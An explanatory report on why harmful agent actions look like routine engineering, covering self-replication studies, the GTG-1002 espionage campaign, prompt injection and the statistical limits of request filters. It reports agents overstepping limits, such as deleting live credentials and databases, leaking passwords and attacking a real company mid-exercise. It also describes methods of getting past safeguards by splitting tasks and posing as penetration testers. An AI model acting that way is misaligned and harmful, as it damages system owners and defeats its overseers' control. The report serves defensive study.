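# Why dangerous agentic capabilities are hard to block when they look like ordinary engineering

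## Which routine skills are in question, and when do they become dangerous?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, in repeated steps. Software engineers give agents routine work such as installing programs, moving files between machines, logging in to databases and restarting crashed software. Intruders do the same things on other people's computers. If developers forbade these actions to keep agents from helping intruders, they would stop ordinary work too. Developers have tried several safeguards, including training the model to decline harmful requests and isolating the machine it works on, but each prevents some useful work in exchange for some protection. How good that tradeoff is depends on what an agent does to a computer and what makes an action harmful.

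### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model on its own only produces text, so software around it, called the harness, runs tools for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the harness adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends all the text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which specifies one action for the harness to run, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a web request. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single request can set off hundreds of calls.

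Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as everything that lets the model act, including the harness, while other writers use the word only for the model at work. The distinction matters for safeguards because the harness can still block an action after the model has chosen it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a harness with tighter permissions, sorts the effects of tool calls into reading files, writing files and executing commands. Execution is by far the broadest, since an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install software. It does all this with the user's privileges, because the operating system does not distinguish an agent working under an engineer's account from the engineer.

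Almost any job of this kind also involves containers, credentials and network access. A container is a program packaged with its files and settings so that it can run on any suitable machine, and its image is the stored package it starts from. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. It works for anyone who presents it, including someone who stole it. Network access is the ability to contact other machines. An agent needs it to fetch an image, and can use the same connection to send files out.

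### Moving a service

Suppose a small company runs a booking service on an old server, and an engineer asks an agent to move it to a new one. The agent does roughly this:

1. It fetches the service's container image.
2. It copies the service's data and settings to the new server.
3. It reads the credential that the service uses to log in to its database.
4. It starts the container on the new server.
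5. It sends the service a test request and checks that it answers.

None of these steps would seem unusual to a colleague, but the same list can be dangerous in different circumstances. If the new server belongs to a stranger who hasn't agreed to host the program, the list describes installing an unauthorised copy, and the last step confirms that the intrusion worked. If the program is also the agent's own software, the list comes close to what researchers measure in self-replication tests. If the customer data belongs to the engineer's former employer, the second step is exfiltration, which means moving data to a place its owner has not allowed. If the credential belongs to another team, the third step is the start of a break-in. The commands might differ from the honest version only in an address or a file name, and an address does not show who owns the machine.

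Defenders have known about this overlap for years. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, and its entry *Deploy Container* (2021) names real attackers who have used the technique. One of them, the hacking group TeamTNT, deployed containers inside victims' systems and moved cryptocurrency-mining software onto their clusters. A companion entry, *Command and Scripting Interpreter*, covers the standard tools for fetching images and running containers, and notes that attackers sometimes fetch legitimate images. Government security agencies call the wider habit "living off the land" (LOTL). Their *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* reports that intruders, including Chinese and Russian state-sponsored ones, camouflage their activity by abusing tools already present on a system.

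The commands carry some evidence. MITRE advises defenders to look for containers that start with unusually broad privileges, which are visible in the command. But it also advises checking whether the image is on an approved list and whether the account belongs to an administrator, and defenders need the organisation's records to check those.

Sorting whole systems by what they can do works no better. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of 113 applied security systems (53.1%) had capabilities that were directly offensive or dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Such overlap is expected in security tools, so the count is weak evidence about coding agents in general. Still, the builders of these systems had security in mind, and the survey concludes that attackers and defenders share the same set of capabilities.

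### The facts that decide

Whether a routine skill is dangerous depends mostly on five facts outside the request: who owns the systems and data, who authorised the action, where the data goes, how many machines the action affects, and what the action is for.

Under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the same keystrokes can be routine maintenance or a crime, depending on the person's entitlement, consent and knowledge. A person secures access to a program or data by causing a computer to copy, move, alter, erase, use or output it, so practically every step of the service move is access. The access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right. The basic offence, which carries up to two years in prison, also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised.

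Authorisation is harder to judge when two parties both have a say. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an agent that acts for customers on Amazon's website with their consent but over Amazon's objection. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order against the agent on August 4, 2026, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Another law firm, ZwillGen, points out that the court did not reach the question of whether the access was authorised. An agent partway through a task has much less information for judging authorisation than an appeals court does.

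Sharing a file can be helpful or a leak, depending on where the file goes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside website. Sending the script to a colleague's folder would have raised no concern, but Anthropic's safeguard for its coding agent, Claude Code, treats posting it to an outside website as exfiltration because the user may consider it confidential.

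Scale is easier to detect automatically, since a harness can count actions. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, notes that non-standard encryption across large parts of a file system usually suggests ransomware rather than a concern for privacy. Purpose is the hardest to detect. Irregular observes that attackers and defenders regularly use the same scanning and debugging tools and differ only in their intention, which a user can easily lie about.

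Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an accident that year in which an agent got ownership and authorisation wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 was given an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and a real company had a web address matching the fictional name. When the model had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, all of which would have scored well against the fictional company.

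In September 2026 Anthropic published a closer assessment. The model had recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. The model almost never tested that assumption. When researchers re-ran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That result is encouraging in a limited way, because this model could act on the missing fact once someone supplied it.

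A model can judge some requests without any of these facts. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in nearly anyone's hands, so a model can refuse a request for one from its wording alone. The request to move the service, however, contains no dangerous words. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point by defining security as a relation between an action and its context, and its formal argument is relevant to every safeguard that checks only the request.

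### Who or what causes the harm

A developer who knows that a service went to the wrong server may still not know why. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might act dangerously: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it encounters instructions that someone has planted, or it has a goal of its own. The list reasonably omits malicious users, because the product it describes protects users from their own agents. A broader list must include malicious users, and it can group overeagerness with mistakes, since both start from a legitimate request. Refusal, in which the model itself declines a request, suits only some of these cases.

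The resemblance to ordinary engineering helps malicious users most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, surveillance and fraud. The model could decline a malicious user's request, but whether it does depends on how much the request reveals about its purpose. Someone who wants to put a program on a stranger's server can ask the model to move a service there without mentioning that the server belongs to someone else.

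In prompt injection, the user is honest, but harmful instructions are hidden in material the agent reads. For example, a settings file for the booking service might contain an instruction to send the database credential to an outside address. *Authority Is Not a String* lists the places where such text can enter a coding agent's context: project documentation, instruction files that load automatically, reusable prompt files, comments in source code and the output of commands. An agent moving a service may well read most of these. Refusing the engineer's request would protect the credential, but the job would not get done. The model could in principle refuse only the planted instruction and continue the job, if it can identify the instruction as planted.

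An overeager action is a step the agent takes to finish the user's task that goes beyond what the user authorised. For testing, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an action outside the authorised set that either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. Qu and colleagues asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, and three deleted an old settings file that held the only copy of the company's live credentials. They also cite two real cases that were worse. In 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS along with a backup.

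Other overeager agents have leaked secrets or bypassed restrictions. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the machine's stored variables and leaked working passwords. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes Claude submitting real forms and working around websites' restrictions. An honest mistake looks much the same from outside. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

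Refusal is the wrong safeguard in all of these cases because the request was legitimate, and a model that declined to tidy the folder or move the service would be over-refusing. The user needed the agent to stop at one particular step and ask. It also helps if the user says more at the start. On matched scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to, and in 17.1% when they removed that statement. They treat the gap mainly as a warning to people who design tests, since an agent that reads its limits in the prompt no longer has to infer them. The gap also shows how often agents overstep because users haven't stated the limits, which users mostly don't.

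The remaining case is a model that pursues a goal of its own, for instance by leaving an extra copy of itself running on the new server. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog does describe test scenarios in which models act against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or steer a human coworker. Refusal is a poor defence here, even in principle, because the model that would have to refuse is the one pursuing the goal.

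It can also be hard to tell a mistake from misalignment. In July 2026 Anthropic judged its break-ins to be closer to an operational failure, but by September it was calling the conduct misaligned. It found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, but it did find recklessness and a habit of interpreting the evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

### Errors and what they cost

A safeguard produces a false positive when it blocks an engineer from moving the company's own service to the company's own server, and a false negative when it allows the copy onto a stranger's server. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it allows. Irregular argues that any policy on dual-use requests will produce some of both errors.

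False positive and false negative rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 service moves in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A safeguard with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% stops 80 of the harmful moves, but it also stops 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the moves it blocks are harmless. False positives also accumulate within a task if the safeguard judges single tool calls rather than whole tasks. If it wrongly blocks one harmless call in 200, a job of 100 harmless calls has about a 39% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once, assuming the errors are independent. They probably are not, since a safeguard that wrongly blocks a command once will tend to block it again.

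Safeguards can make an agent less useful in several ways that are hard to compare. They prevent some tasks from starting. Other tasks fail partway because the agent lacks a file or connection it needs, and a partly moved service can be worse than one that nobody touched. Safeguards also cause delays and require spending on extra computation and on engineers to configure the restrictions. The demand on people's attention is the easiest problem to overlook. Anthropic reports that people who have to approve every action gradually stop reading what they approve.

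The harm an error does also depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model checks the riskier actions, a wrongful block usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. If every wrongful block ended the session instead, an engineer could lose an afternoon of work at the same false positive rate.

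## How do routine steps add up to a dangerous operation?

A person could check all five steps of the booking service's move in a minute. Larger operations take hundreds or thousands of tool calls, often spread over many sessions, and most of those calls would look like maintenance. This is true even when an AI model copies itself to new machines or an agent carries out an espionage campaign, two capabilities that AI companies and governments treat as especially dangerous.

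### Self-replication

An AI model self-replicates when it copies itself to another computer and starts the copy there. If the copies can do the same, switching off one machine no longer stops the program. A working copy needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the harness, and a server program that runs the model and answers requests.

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 20 task families in four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. Much of this is ordinary systems administration. Operations staff rent servers, install software on them and make sure it keeps running after a restart, and an agent needs the same skills to run a copy of itself. Exfiltrating weights is the exception, at least when the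 owner has protected them.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would meet it. AISI also scored the skills separately and never tested a model on the whole job in one run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found several of the skills improving in results from the third quarter of 2025, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

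Air and colleagues combined these steps in one experiment in May 2026. Each run used two containers on an isolated network, one holding the agent and the other a web application with a deliberate security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second container, take its login credentials and install a working model and harness there. The prompt did not describe the flaw, and no human stepped in afterwards. Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

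The researchers scored each run against eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the web application, getting the credentials, logging in to the target and gaining full administrator control. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, moving the weights across, starting the server and getting an answer from the copy. Only getting the credentials is plainly an attack, because the agent had to exploit the flaw to reach them. Administrators routinely log in to machines and switch to full control, and the account in the study could switch without a further password. The copying steps are the same ones any engineer takes to set up a model on a new server. In a later test, a different flaw let agents run commands on the target directly, so gaining control could also be part of the attack.

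The table gives the share of runs that reached four of the milestones, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Administrator control | Weights copied | Server started | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
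| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

The older Claude and GPT models had almost no trouble with the attack but failed at the ordinary engineering that came after it. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in every run but produced a working copy in only 6%. Opus 4.6 took control about as often and produced a working copy in 81%, so practically all of the improvement over nine months came from getting better at moving large files and getting a server to run. Paying customers want those skills, and a developer who improves them for customers also improves the model's ability to self-replicate.

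This pattern depends partly on how easy the researchers made the break-in. Each application had one simple flaw, no defences, and login credentials stored where the flaw would expose them. Real applications are rarely set up this way, and against a well-defended target, more runs would presumably fail at the attack. Air and colleagues also attribute most of the late failures to file transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text, rather than to lack of ability. Still, an earlier experiment they cite is consistent with the pattern. In 2025, Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the target, so no attack was needed, and a much older Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts.

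The models refused often but inconsistently. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, and Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40. The larger Qwen3.5 model refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third, though the task was equally harmful each time. The researchers attribute the 78% rate to the third target's name appearing in the prompt. The prompts also explicitly asked for a break-in, which gave the models a reason to refuse.

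In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented server in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies spread to Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. However, the researchers had prepared and named each target, and each had an expensive graphics processor capable of running the model. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory. They also measured only whether models can replicate when told to, and they note that AISI saw no model try it spontaneously.

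A newer experiment suggests that an agent doesn't need to be reliable to spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) driven by a language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers released it from one machine into another artificial network, an isolated group of varied computers. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the copies already running kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked.

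### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It called the group GTG-1002, attributed it to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected credentials and tried them on other systems, then sorted the stolen data and documented the work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

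In one example from Anthropic's account, the agent spent two to six hours stealing a database, and a human operator spent five to twenty minutes on it. A database administrator would recognise most of the agent's actions: it logged in, worked out how the tables fitted together, ran queries, and downloaded, sorted and summarised the results. It also extracted scrambled passwords and created a hidden account for later use, and those actions are harder to explain as routine work. The campaign's tools were mostly standard open-source programs for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

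The operators used this resemblance in two ways. They falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. Claude had little means of checking who had authorised the work. They also built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to separate Claude agents, while the program kept track of the overall plan. Anthropic wrote that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

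The campaign's sustained activity exposed it. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, several per second. Detecting such a pattern requires looking at many actions together, and here detection came after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented publicly available information as a discovery.

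Outside experts mostly disputed how much the agent had done by itself. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and described a hybrid in which people directed an AI system that strung the tasks together. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the story was probably overstated. Others complained that outsiders couldn't use or check the account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that Anthropic had not given defenders any technical traces to search for in their own systems. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency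 had confirmed Anthropic's attribution, which China's embassy called "unfounded speculation".

The division into tasks drew much less doubt. Ajao listed it among the details that "ring true", and Mitrokotsa thought the attackers had got past Claude's safety training mainly by presenting the work as penetration testing and splitting it into tasks. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques, describes the same method, but it appears to follow Anthropic's account and so adds little independent support. Whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work, it performed parts of an attack that it might well have refused to carry out as a whole.

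Anthropic staff later compared GTG-1002 with other attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of actors they rated as medium risk. They conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it chained the techniques together into an operation that an agent could mostly run. The score is limited evidence for this, because it also depends on who the attacker is and how much damage they did. A state-backed group that breached government agencies would score highly however it organised the work.

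In the same data, logging in to machines remotely, using valid accounts and packing up collected files were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole population. An administrator does all of these in a normal week. The numbers are small, however, with fewer than 12 of the 832 actors using a model for remote logins.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the method it had first documented with GTG-1002. Anyone can download software that reproduces much of this method.

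### When every step is permitted

A sequence of steps can be harmful in a particular setting even when every step is permitted. Suppose that each step of a harmful operation also occurs in some legitimate job, and that a safeguard judges each step without knowing the setting or what came before. The operation succeeds if the safeguard allows every step, but blocking any step also makes some legitimate job fail.

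Researchers made versions of this argument before agents could do much. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued that no refusal mechanism can guarantee safety, because a user can assemble some harmful results from harmless answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested a variant with two models. The stronger model refused harmful requests, while the weaker one mostly complied but was not very capable. In their main experiment, they tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They asked the stronger model for a secure program, then had the weaker model add the flaw.

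Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. Opus, the stronger model, wrote only secure code. Jones and colleagues also had each model try the two-stage method by itself, which helped very little, so in this pair the gain came from combining the models. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus. Jones and colleagues list their use of GPT-4 for grading as a limitation, and all of these models are now far out of date.

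The same pattern appeared in September 2026 with a much stronger model and much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired to get past the model's safeguards. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented flaw inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective.

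The testers nevertheless reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one was a case of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other 10, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational and also allowed, such as writing a fix and a test for it, explaining a class of flaw or building a small utility. None of these requests revealed the target or the overall aim to Fable 5.1.

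Six of the 10 attempts produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only with the help of a second, less capable model. In three, the second model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless material. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the second model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target. This is close to the division of labour that Jones and colleagues described two years earlier.

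Anthropic finds the result fairly reassuring because the attempts needed a lot of manual work and did not carry over between tasks. It also expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. The company reports no test of that expectation, but if it is correct, Fable 5.1 contributed little to the four exploits. Anthropic also used its own policy to judge breaks of its own safeguards. Still, the testers had good reason to look for a more direct way past the safeguards and apparently did not find one. This suggests that splitting up a task is one of the last methods left once a safeguard catches open requests.

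### Steps that are recognisable alone

The argument fails where a step has few legitimate uses. GTG-1002 had Claude write exploits for specific flaws in specific organisations' systems, and that work doesn't look like moving a booking service however finely it is divided. The self-replication study also included such a step, because the agent had to use forgery to get past a login page or extract a password from a database that was not supposed to reveal it. Subject filters have the best chance of catching steps like these.

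Recognisable steps are also common. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. More recently, GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, set agents to rewrite its malware repeatedly until no security product detected it. GTG-1002 therefore does not show that most attackers disguise their work well. However, the 67% figure probably overstates how often attackers make recognisably malicious requests, because Anthropic could study only accounts that it had already caught and understood in some detail. An attacker whose every request looked like routine maintenance would be less likely to appear in the data.

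Even when code is clearly an exploit, the code alone doesn't show who authorised it. Penetration testers write exploits as part of their job, so defensive testing was a good pretence for GTG-1002 to choose.

An attacker may also be able to get the one recognisable step elsewhere. In all four of Trajectory Labs' working exploits, a weaker model supplied the part that Fable 5.1's safeguards would have been most likely to catch. Blocking that step still helps if only the best models can do it, but it helps much less if a freely available model or a moderately skilled person can.

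Some intrusions barely need such a step, because the attacker starts with a working credential. In one breach that Anthropic described in September 2026, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

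## Why can the request alone not show whether an action is harmful?

An intruder with a stolen credential can send an agent the same request, word for word, as the credential's owner. A filter that reads only the request cannot tell the two people apart. Harmful and legitimate requests usually differ somewhat on average, but probability theory sets an exact limit on how well a filter can use that difference to separate them.

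A filter here means anything that uses the text of a request to decide whether to block it, including a model that reads the request and refuses.

### The limit on any filter

Let f1(r) be the share of harmful requests that have the exact wording r, and let f0(r) be the share of legitimate requests that have it. A filter blocks each wording with some probability b(r) between 0 and 1. It therefore catches a share Σ b(r) f1(r) of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share Σ b(r) f0(r) of the legitimate ones. The difference is

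share caught − share wrongly blocked = Σ b(r) [f1(r) − f0(r)].

This sum is largest for a filter that blocks every wording with f1(r) > f0(r) and allows everything else. The value it then reaches is called the total variation distance between f1 and f0:

d = ½ Σ |f1(r) − f0(r)|.

The distance d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no wording in common. For any filter, the share of harmful requests it catches minus the share of harmless requests it blocks is at most d. Equivalently, its false positive rate and false negative rate add up to at least 1 − d.

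A filter can catch harmful requests without blocking legitimate ones only to the extent that the two are worded differently. If d is 0.1, a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests must also block at least 80% of legitimate ones.

The share of legitimate requests blocked can be higher than this minimum. Suppose 11% of harmful requests to move a service also ask the agent to delete the old server's logs, 1% of legitimate ones do, and the remaining requests are identical across the two groups. The distance is 0.1. Blocking every request that mentions the logs catches 11% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, which is a reasonable trade. But to catch 90% of the harmful requests, the filter also has to block most of the identical requests at random, so it blocks about 89% of legitimate requests.

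A more intelligent filter can estimate f1 and f0 better and so get closer to the limit d, but it can't exceed d. The same limit applies to a filter that reads single tool calls, where the input is the text of the command instead of the request.

Users' explanations don't help much either, because they are part of the wording. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety training and output filters infer context from the user's text, so an attacker can invent that context. If honest engineers start writing that they have permission, dishonest ones can too, and f1 moves towards f0.

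The size of d depends on which legitimate requests one considers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a method for detecting harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. The method separated harmful prompts well from routine chat requests, but less well from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The detector in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven benchmarks, and none in the coding and mathematics sets. But harmless benchmark exercises are easy to distinguish from harmful prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle two requests to move a service that differ only in who owns the server.

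### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a share p of all requests is harmful. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a request with wording r is harmful is

q = p f1(r) / [p f1(r) + (1 − p) f0(r)].

If the wording is equally common in both groups, f1(r) and f0(r) cancel and q equals p, so the request leaves the filter's best estimate at the base rate.

Let H be the harm that a correct block prevents and R the cost of a wrong refusal. On average, a block prevents qH and costs (1 − q)R, so it pays only if

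H / R > (1 − q) / q.

If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the wording is uninformative, blocking is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 99,999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal wastes an hour of an engineer's time, the harm must be as bad as losing about 100,000 hours, or some 50 years of full-time work. If the wording is 100 times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones, the probability q that the request is harmful rises to about one in 1,000, and the harm needs to be only about 1,000 times as bad as the refusal.

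Refusing to give a recipe for a nerve agent is sensible under the same formula because the harm is enormous and few people have a legitimate need for the answer. H should count only the harm that the block prevents, which may be little if the attacker can use another model.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a refusal policy built on similar quantities. They accept that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the request alone, so they ignore the stated purpose and score the technical content. Their scores for offensive risk and defensive benefit correspond roughly to H and R, and their estimate of how often legitimate users make such a request is close to f0. In one example, a user wants an agent to collect credential files from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs.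 Security experts judged this combination unusual in defensive work, so the content does provide some evidence about intent. However, the scores are expert judgements, and the framework makes the tradeoff between risk and benefit explicit without measuring it.

### False alarms when harm is rare

When harmful actions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the harmful actions are fairly easy to recognise. Suppose agents take 10 million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter misses 10% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It catches 90 harmful actions and flags 99,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. This happens even though the filter is good, since error rates this low are possible only if d is at least 0.89.

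Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than catching the last few harmful actions:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

If the filter caught all 100 harmful actions, the last figure would rise only to 50%.

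This calculation comes from research on intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small hypothetical site whose computers produce a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions a day, each of which affects ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because harmless events so heavily outnumber intrusions.

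Axelsson also worried that the people answering the alarms would stop trusting them. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. A filter that blocks automatically avoids this problem because nobody has to read its alarms, but in the example it also blocks 99,999 legitimate steps by agents.

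*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for more evidence before acting when a system has few hackers among many users. If the filter in the example acted only when three independent signals, each with the same error rates, all flagged an action, it would stop about 73 harmful actions and only 10 harmless ones. But three filters that read the same request would not be independent, because they would share many of their mistakes, and together they still could not exceed d.

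### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers make the stronger claim that reliable filtering is impossible in principle. Many of the theorems they have proved concern the difficulty of working out what a program will do, which doesn't arise in the service move because everyone knows what the program does.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave an early argument of this kind. Suppose someone has a detector that correctly labels every program as a virus or not a virus. Cohen describes a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector labels it as not a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

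The proof does not rule out imperfect detectors. Cohen noted that each virus can be detected by some scheme, though no single scheme can detect them all. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice, even though none can work in theory.

Cohen's discussion of detecting viruses by their behaviour is closer to the problem with agents. He wrote that the system services a virus uses "are legitimate in legitimate uses". By his definition, even a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) is a virus when it compiles a new version of itself.

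Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues extended the argument to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They used Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A perfect filter for harmful code would have to decide this. The researchers concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, although checking programs remains hard in practice.

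Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no guardrail on an agent's tool calls can block every program in a dangerous class and block nothing else. Restricting the agent to approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of them is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. Limits on memory and running time make it possible in principle to decide whether a program belongs to the class, but Franco and Gershenson show that the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

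One definition counts a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like a dangerous reference program. This definition cannot separate a company's own copy of its booking service from the copy on a stranger's server, because the two behave identically. Whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general, but even a complete account of what the program does would not show who owns the server.

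These are also worst-case results. They guarantee that every filter fails on some input, but not that such inputs are common. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) is explicit about this limit. It proves that if no algorithm can fully decide a policy, any filter that reliably enforces the policy must also exclude infinitely many permitted outputs. But the theorem only counts strings of text, and the excluded ones may be worthless. By contrast, the total variation bound limits average performance, but calculating that limit requires an estimate of d.

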